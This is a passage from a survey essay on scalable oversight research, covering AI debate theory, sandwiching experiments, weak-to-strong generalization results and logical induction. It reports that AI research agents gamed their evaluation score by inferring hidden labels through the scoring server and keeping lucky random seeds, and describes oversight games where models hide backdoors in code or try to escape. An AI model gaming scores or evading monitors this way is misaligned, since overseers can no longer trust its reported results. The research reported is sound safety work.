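Irving and colleagues also apply debate to the everyday question of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bob's suggestion of Bali was a good enough answer to her original suggestion of Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than comparing every beach and climate, so the judge relies on the debaters to choose the strongest line.

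### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To find out how much a debate could settle in theory, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The same judge can settle harder questions when the debaters may make more statements.

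| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class of problems | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P | Supervised learning |
| One | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept whatever y is | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many in the length of q | the alternation of "some" and "whatever" continues | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

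PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if it takes exponential time. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a program can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. A debate between perfect players can solve any PSPACE problem, because a textbook theorem shows how to express the problem as an alternation of the kind in the last row, and the debate works out its value. Amplification should reach the same class in theory, because PSPACE is also the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve.

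The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge has limited computing power but never makes an error. Irving and colleagues called their argument an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded only that, in principle, the supervision need not limit what a system can learn.

Human judges, unlike error-free algorithms, tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Many of their decisions also depend on weighing several pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might learn to be honest and forget how to expose a lie, and then one of them could win by lying again.

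The experiment in *AI safety via debate* was very small. Two agents each tried to steer a classifier toward an answer by revealing a few pixels of a handwritten digit. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Assuming unlimited computing power hid a serious difficulty. In the game about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But in some debates from experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, the honest debater could tell that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

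*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the obfuscated arguments problem with an example from Barnes, slightly simplified here. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters know she is wrong about one range, but neither can tell which. Bob has to guess, and he loses if he guesses wrong. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range again and he has to guess again. She can therefore defend a false claim with very little effort.

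Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) with a debate protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computing time. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

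Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the short debate and gives Bob an easier task:

1. Alice answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. He doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

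Alice earns a reward in each round if she has correctly identified an error in Bob's probabilities, and loses if she has the direction wrong. In the last round, for example, she receives

*a* × (*h* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability, *h* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise, and *a* is +1 if Alice called *p* too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob loses whatever she gains.

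In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. If Alice has no better information, the range she picks probably contains no factor, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she then divides that range into ten, his error falls to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can limit Alice's average winnings in this way without much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

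Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn this claim. So in the worst case, a 1/4 chance of error in each favourable study is enough to overturn the conclusion every time, and ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10. Alice may lose with a correct but unstable argument, so the protocol can reject true claims, but it should not reward false ones.

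These guarantees may be hard to use in training. An honest Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels of division. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, while her reward or loss in the last round alone can be as large as 1. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to split her argument into only two or three parts at a time.

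Three of the present authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from the way the preprint defined stability. Yudkowsky's fictional rocket researcher valued mathematics for exposing mistakes like this one.

### Sandwiching

An experiment on oversight needs a task that the supervisors can't judge but someone else can. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to meet both requirements. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. Cotra called the method sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

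Her example was to test whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Experts would then judge the results, and researchers would use their verdict to improve the method before the next trial. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check systems that outperform all of them.

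Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. They gave participants 100 multiple-choice questions and a chat window with a 52-billion-parameter language model. One group of five answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which require specialised knowledge. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The researchers scored the answers against existing answer keys and used no live experts.

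| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who had the model's help did better than they or the model did alone. Their average scores closed about 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU and about 63% on QuALITY. The expert figures are rough, though, and the QuALITY experts had no time limit. Participants learnt to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation between questions, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

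The conditions were easier than those a real overseer would face. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The researchers also excluded one person from each of the two groups of five, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, already better than the model. Excluding them was reasonable given the design, but it left eight participants.

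The participants were overconfident, which is more worrying than their average score. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes believed the model's false statements because they sounded plausible, even though it had been trained to be helpful and nobody had asked it to mislead them.

### Debate with weaker judges

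By 2024, language models were good enough to debate in ordinary English. Khan and others published *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, and Kenton and others tested weak language models as judges of stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) summarises both as finding that a judge can become more accurate when it interacts with a stronger agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that Kenton's group also studied conditions in which weak judges fail.

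Engels and colleagues wanted to know how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini". To measure ability, they used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

Each model had a general rating from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers fitted lines relating the general rating to the Guard and Houdini ratings, then used them to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher.

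| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, using the best number of steps for each game. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, as in Christiano's bootstrapping post. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps with a 90% chance each would succeed only 59% of the time.

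A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, so the result for debate is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. The fitted lines for debate are more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters did not get better at winning. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but the lines were nearly flat on a fourth, BoolQ. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from greater ability than defenders did.

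The estimate for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest Houdinis did little better than break even against the weakest Guards. The estimate depends on fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assumed would continue. They also only prompted the models to deceive, and a system trained to deceive, or one with its own reason to, might behave differently.

### Critics and other overseers in 2026

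Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested a method that requires less of the weaker party than debate does. A weak model reads a stronger model's answer and suggests what to reconsider, and the stronger model revises. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.7% alone. It solved 75.0%, only two more problems, after comments from a model with 1.7 billion parameters that could solve only 40% by itself.

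The gains were larger when the stronger model had 16 attempts and Jin and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of them was right. With a different pair of models on IFEval, a test of following instructions, comments raised the score from 77.8% to 90.8%. When the researchers instead reused a comment that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find one, the score was still 88.0%. Most of the improvement on IFEval therefore seems to come from having another try.

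On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the content of the critic's comments mattered more. The score was 83.8% without comments, 90.4% with ordinary comments and 83.3% with harmful ones.

Jin and colleagues also trained the stronger model on the criticism, after filtering out comments that hadn't led to a correct answer. This filter needs the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a system on problems that people can't solve. Counting a problem as solved when any of 16 answers is correct has the same limitation, since somebody has to recognise the correct one.

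Overman and Bayati combined the scores of several weaker overseers to restrain a stronger agent. On a modified programming benchmark, they kept a deliberately misaligned agent's violation rate close to a chosen target.

### What the laboratories use

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in October that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, though they acknowledge progress in limited scenarios.

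The laboratories' accounts, as Bodkin and colleagues quote them, are consistent with this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describes a process in which reviews are automatic and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model Astra to read what another copy produced.

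An automatic reviewer partly resembles the critic in recursive reward modelling, but that critic helps a person to judge, and people also judge the critic. The quoted accounts describe models checking models and include no measurement of whether this helps a person to catch mistakes. They are also a small selection, and a company may use methods it hasn't described, so the statement is better evidence about what laboratories have published than about what they do.

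Bodkin and colleagues add that AI systems may produce more output than humans can review long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, the 2016 definition, in which the number of careful human judgements is limited, describes the laboratories' most immediate problem better than the 2022 definition does.

### Which rule deserves the credit

Judging by the dated texts, both rules deserve some credit for the origin of scalable oversight. Christiano's bootstrapping post can't have followed from the rule he published in 2016. But the target was prosaic AI, since his follow-up already took a learning algorithm as given, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deals throughout with machine learning, and Irving and colleagues wanted a method that would not restrict how the agents were designed.

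But the ideas first came from theory. Irving and colleagues report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they worked out what perfect debaters could do at a time when language models could not yet hold a useful debate. They drew on complexity theory and owed little to MIRI's work on idealised agents. A researcher who followed the prosaic rule and started with experiments might have gone straight to improving RLHF.

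Part of the problem would probably have come up anyway. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would be useful outside safety, and any company that pays for human ratings has a reason to reduce the number it needs. Commercial need less convincingly explains why somebody in 2014 worried about supervising systems smarter than people.

Researchers have made limited progress on the problem. Cotra proposed comparing non-experts' results with an expert standard, and when Bowman and colleagues later ran their experiment, assisted participants moved closer to that standard. Theorists have also reduced the computing power an honest debater needs, although each solution has its own restrictions. But outside debate, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates below 14% for a 400-point gap.

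The obfuscated arguments problem is the clearest evidence that research on debate was fruitful. The original theorem assumed unlimited computing power, and Barnes's experiments revealed a difficulty that this assumption had hidden. *Unbounded analysis* warns that theoretical work can hide difficulties in this way. After the experiments, researchers could identify the assumption that had failed and design protocols without it, much as Lakatos recommended when someone finds a counterexample to a proof. They discovered the difficulty in 2020 because they had tried debate before the theory was finished.

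## Weak-to-strong supervision: from a theoretical worry to a measurable task

Amplification and debate are ways to improve a supervisor's judgement. Researchers can also leave that judgement as it is and look for training methods that let a capable model outperform its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) turned this idea into an experiment that needs no human supervisors. A small language model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a much larger model learns from those labels.

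### The question before the experiment

Burns and colleagues thought earlier alignment research had left a gap. Some researchers had directly addressed the problem of supervising superhuman systems, but only in theory or on toy problems. Burns and colleagues put the original debate paper in this group, along with work on idealised agents by Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI. Others had run experiments on real models, such as Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, but without the difficulties that superhuman models may bring. Burns and colleagues wanted to keep the central difficulty while running many quick experiments.

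"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes sandwiching and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as related to its own set-up. It takes from work on ELK the worry that a model trained on human judgements may learn to predict what a human would say, including any mistakes, instead of reporting what it knows.

Yudkowsky had already endorsed a version of the question. In early March 2021, he and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft of Ajeya Cotra's proposal for sandwiching, which included a medical example about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 had a lot of medical knowledge. But nobody knew where in the model that knowledge was or how to make the model apply it, and he thought everyone would die if this was still true of superhuman systems.

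Yudkowsky was less keen on Cotra's proposed method, which was to retrain the model with an outside signal in a way that would still work for larger models and harder tasks. He had more hope for methods that looked inside the model for the knowledge. He wanted a call for research to state the problem and leave the method open, because in his view 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. Cotra summed up his position as "cautious relative optimism", compared with his view of other alignment work outside MIRI, and he agreed.

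He also warned against reading too much into a success. Researchers might get good answers from poor feedback while the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or while its surroundings stayed the same as in training. He wanted them to list every condition that had held in the experiment and might be necessary for the result.

Hubinger worried that people would spend most of their time on product engineering, and would rather have asked them to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra thought that would lead them to correct mistakes humans can already spot. She also wrote that Christiano's worst-case standard was probably impossible to meet, and that a less strict standard that depended on how models actually behave might work fine. Hubinger agreed that Christiano was probably attempting the impossible but expected to learn a lot from the attempt.

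Before anyone ran the experiment, Yudkowsky, a founder of the theory-first school, and Cotra, an advocate of work on current models, agreed that this was a good problem but disagreed about where to look for the answer. The exchange doesn't show that MIRI's rule led anyone to the problem, though, because Yudkowsky was responding to Cotra's draft.

### The set-up and its measure

Burns and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. The experiment has three steps:

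1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label a new set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when it uses everything it knows.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

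PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 75%, PGR is 12/15 = 0.8. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. A supervisor at 74%, a student at 74.8% and a ceiling of 75% also give 0.8. Researchers can calculate it only where they have the correct answers, so they can use it to compare methods in advance but not to check whether a method has worked on a question that nobody can answer.

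There were good reasons to expect either success or failure. A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and score 0. But a model that can write complicated programs probably already represents whether a program does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to indicate which of its existing representations the supervisor wants it to use.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

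The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them chess puzzles, 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, and pairs of ChatGPT replies, for which a model had to predict which reply people had preferred. This last task is reward modelling, the job of the second model in RLHF.

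| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student | Confidence loss: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to none with the smallest supervisors; over 40% in some cases where the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations: another 10–20% |

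The confidence loss is a second term in the quantity that training minimises. Suppose the weak label is "no", but the student assigns 90% probability to "yes". Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards "no", while the added term pushes it towards greater confidence in "yes", so it can keep its answer despite the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for small students, as one would expect, since the method helps only when a student that confidently disagrees with its supervisor is usually right.

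The chess result tested Christiano's 2014 bootstrapping idea. When the researchers trained a large model directly on a small one's labels, its accuracy stopped improving as the size gap between the two widened, but it kept rising when they passed the labels up through two models of intermediate size. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. In both, a wider gap had not reduced PGR, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

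Burns and colleagues also found that every student copied some of its supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse during its first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Yet larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

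One result concerned the model's internals, which Yudkowsky had wanted people to study. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels scored 72%, while full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, a new probe trained on correct labels scored 78%. Training on faulty labels had made the true answer easier to find inside the model, though the researchers still needed correct labels to find it.

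### Two ways the analogy could mislead

A small model supervising a large one differs from a person supervising a superhuman system in at least two ways. Burns and colleagues warned that both could make their results look too good.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiments and the future problem "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because developers train them on so much human text. They may therefore easily copy a human supervisor's mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a much smaller language model. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes is weak evidence against the worry about ELK, because these students had never learnt to imitate their supervisors.

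The other difference is pretraining leakage. One of the language tasks consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining text very likely included similar questions answered by people who knew the subject. GPT-4 would therefore have already seen answers far better than its supervisor's. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from, so any superhuman knowledge it has may be harder to bring out.

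To see whether the effect depended on such leakage, the team tried image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students had learnt from images without labels. They still did significantly better than AlexNet, which shows that leaked labels aren't necessary for the effect. However, people can easily recognise what is in these pictures, so the test doesn't cover superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues also suggested having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models, which would deal with part of the imitation problem.

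### When a student can outdo its teacher

Theorists have since tried to explain when the effect occurs. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), one key mechanism is that a student inherits only those of its supervisor's errors that it can represent. In the simplest case, where the student can represent the truth exactly, it beats its supervisor by the average squared size of the errors it can't represent.

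Otherwise training on weak labels can also do harm, and Li and Cai give an example in which nobody could tell beforehand. Suppose each question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Here are two possibilities for the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
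|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. The supervisor is also far more accurate in the case where it outperforms the student. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can distinguish the two cases. Their proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole neural network. Still, the example is a reason to doubt that people could safely supervise a system without any trusted answers.

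Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, were more pessimistic about plain fine-tuning. In their model it leaves the student somewhere between the weak labels and its own original behaviour, and both are wrong. If η measures how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour, its expected squared error is at least

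(1/(1+η))² × (supervisor's bias)² + (η/(1+η))² × (original model's bias)².

With η = 1, a quarter of each squared bias remains. Lowering η leaves more of the supervisor's bias, and raising it leaves more of the original model's.

Their remedy is to show the strong model some weak answers as examples, have it write new answers, and train on those. They tested this by asking the model to talk like a pirate. The weak model answered in the right style but said that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After seeing other pirate answers from the weak model, GPT-3.5 correctly named Paul Newman in the same style. It used the weak answers as a hint about what people wanted and got the facts from its own knowledge. The proof assumes that the strong model can already produce the desired behaviour, which is much the same hope that Burns and colleagues started from.

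A language model would acquire that knowledge during pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at successive points during pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so emerged later, in what they call a phase transition, and tended to be greater where the models had come to represent concepts as simple directions in their internal activity.

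Their theory is consistent with this. In a simplified model of learning, a student that starts from random settings can't learn a hard concept even from correct labels, but pretraining can start it close enough to the truth for weak labels to move it closer. Improvement then stops at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. The worst-case proof guarantees this improvement only if the student starts within a few degrees of the true direction, at most 6.1° in the worked examples. In simulations, about 50° was sometimes close enough, so relying only on the proof would have meant dismissing most of the cases that worked.

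Elicitation explains only part of the gain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the similarity between supervisor and student before training strongly predicts the gain, and it found signs that students acquire some knowledge they lacked from the supervisor. Its appendix mentions three small supervisors that the researchers removed from the analysis because training on their labels had made students worse on some tasks. The reported gains therefore apply only to supervisors above some minimum quality, and nobody knows whether people would meet that minimum when supervising a superhuman system.

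### Choosing which labels to believe

Several newer methods try to identify which weak labels are reliable. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model learns to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it predicts that it does, it trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several supervisors and lets the strong model learn how much weight to give each. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was.

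In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network to predict whether the weak teacher's answer is right, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes the answer. They then keep only the labels that this network rates most highly. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, 98% of the labels they kept were correct, although the teacher averaged only 52.6% on the tests.

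The results look close to perfect, but they depend heavily on how recovery is measured. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculate it starting from the untrained student's score, while PGR starts from the teacher's. The last column below applies the PGR formula to their figures for a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.6 billion.

| Student's training | Accuracy | Recovery from untrained student | PGR |
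|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 86.8% | 0.97 |
| Trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 101.3% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 100% | 1 |

A student with no training gets a PGR of 0.78 because it was already much better than its teacher. The comparison with the 2023 results is loose, since Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned their supervisors on correct labels. But a high PGR means little unless we know how the student would have done without supervision.

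The method needs correct labels from a related source to train the network that estimates trust. It works when the new questions have the same format as the old ones, but less well when the format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess. A more basic problem is that the teacher in real oversight would be a person, and nobody can read a person's internal activity this way.

Some of the latest work has a purely practical motive. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, wanted to save money. Reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model, so they ran it there and looked for a way to pass on the benefit. Plain imitation failed. A student that scored 56.7% on AIME mathematics problems from 2024 fell to about 50% when it imitated a teacher that scored 51.3%. Feng and colleagues therefore compared the teacher before and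 after its own reinforcement learning, and rewarded the student for the choices that this training had made more likely:

reward = log P(after) − log P(before).

The subtraction removes the tendencies the small model had all along. The same student's score rose to 63.1%. But the small model was trained on problems whose answers a program could check, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that lack such reliable supervision.

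### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did the research on weak-to-strong supervision. Two of the five authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the OpenAI experiment.

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task that had produced the worst results in 2023. Wen and colleagues also prepared two tasks that involved judging the correctness of mathematics solutions and of programs. They tested on questions from the same sources as the training data and on harder or different questions.

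Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, and they could share findings on a common forum. The agents couldn't see the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After 800 hours of combined work they had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

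The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working ten hours a day for a week put in 140 hours, less than a fifth of what the agents had, and the agents started with the humans' code. The agents also had unlimited submissions, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions. Even so, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone. The agents' different starting points also mattered, since agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

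Most of their ideas were simple. One, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and corrects its labels by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student leans 80% towards reply A, while the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds on A are then

(0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.7,

or about 73%. The student trains on that figure instead of on the teacher's "B", and the process repeats with the student's improved predictions. A method that scored 0.93 began with contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a representation of truth without using labels. That is closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for in 2021 than to a purely outside signal.

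Wen and colleagues then applied two of the best methods to tasks the agents had not worked on, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

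The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They found patterns in the data that revealed answers without the teacher's help, used the scoring server to infer hidden labels, and tried many random starting points to keep the luckiest. Wen and colleagues fixed some of these flaws, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The scores on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed their ideas on those tasks.

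Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the idea as the Bayesian method that had scored 0.78, but Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' best method. Neither account reports how the method that scored 0.97 would do at that scale.

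Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the model's preferences between replies were too weak. In the example above, if the student has no preference, the odds become 1 × (0.4/0.6), and the corrected label is still the teacher's "B" with 60% confidence, so the method can't correct the teacher. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences would help, but they hadn't tried one.

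### Origin, tractability and fruitfulness

The 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues draws on both theory and the prosaic rule. They took the worry about copying human mistakes from theoretical work on ELK, but they took their systems from current practice and began with the likely failure of RLHF. Their choice to replace the human supervisor with a small model fits the prosaic rule much better than the worst-case standard. Someone applying the worst-case standard would have rejected plain fine-tuning after thinking of a student that copies its supervisor, and the confidence loss after thinking of one that is confidently wrong. Burns and colleagues could think of those failures too, but they ran experiments to see how often they happened.

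Part of this problem would have come up even without any concern about catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers had studied noisy labels and teacher-student training for years, though seldom with a student far more capable than its teacher. Feng and colleagues show that saving money is reason enough to study that case. And if the effect appears only after enough pretraining, as Yao and colleagues found, nobody could have discovered it in language models in 2016. Following the prosaic rule led people to such models, but theorists already had a question to study when the models became available.

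Weak-to-strong supervision is more clearly tractable than debate or sandwiching. Burns and colleagues defined PGR in 2023, and three years later it rose from 0.23 to 0.97 on one fixed pair of models. The 0.97 isn't comparable with the nearly 80% reported in 2023, which came from different models and tasks. A method can also raise PGR in one setting by exploiting features that another lacks, as the trial on Sonnet 4 suggests.

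It has also been fruitful, and some of the failures were useful. The experiments found that larger students copy their teachers' mistakes less faithfully, the opposite of what one might reasonably have guessed before 2023. Somerstep and colleagues asked what plain fine-tuning can't fix and found a different way to use weak labels. The failure on Sonnet 4 was specific enough to suggest what to try next. The poor results on reward modelling have been less productive. Burns and colleagues could not say why it was so much harder than the language tasks, and a high score on one pair of small models doesn't explain it.

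Anthropic chose this problem for its agents because it was unusually easy to automate, with a single objective score to improve. At $22 an hour, a laboratory can buy a great deal of work on any problem with such a score, but not yet on one that researchers are still trying to define. Results on measurable problems will therefore probably multiply faster from now on, whether or not those problems matter more.

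## What the theory-first and worst-case rules produced

Few of the problems that theorists chose came with a score to improve. Progress has ranged from a finished theorem to almost none.

### Probabilities for unproved theorems

Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so gives every theorem a probability of 1, even those nobody has proved. Real reasoners can't do this. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π should give a 50% chance that it is even, although the answer is already fixed. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda included this problem, known as logical uncertainty, because a system that plans ahead has to guess the results of calculations it has no time to carry out.

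*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, answers it with an imaginary market:

1. Every mathematical sentence has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. Each day the market sets prices for the shares. The price of a share is the market's probability for that sentence.
3. A slow but reliable process keeps proving theorems, which settles what some of the shares are worth.
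4. Traders buy and sell at the market's prices. They include every strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time.

A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit. A trader exploits a market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

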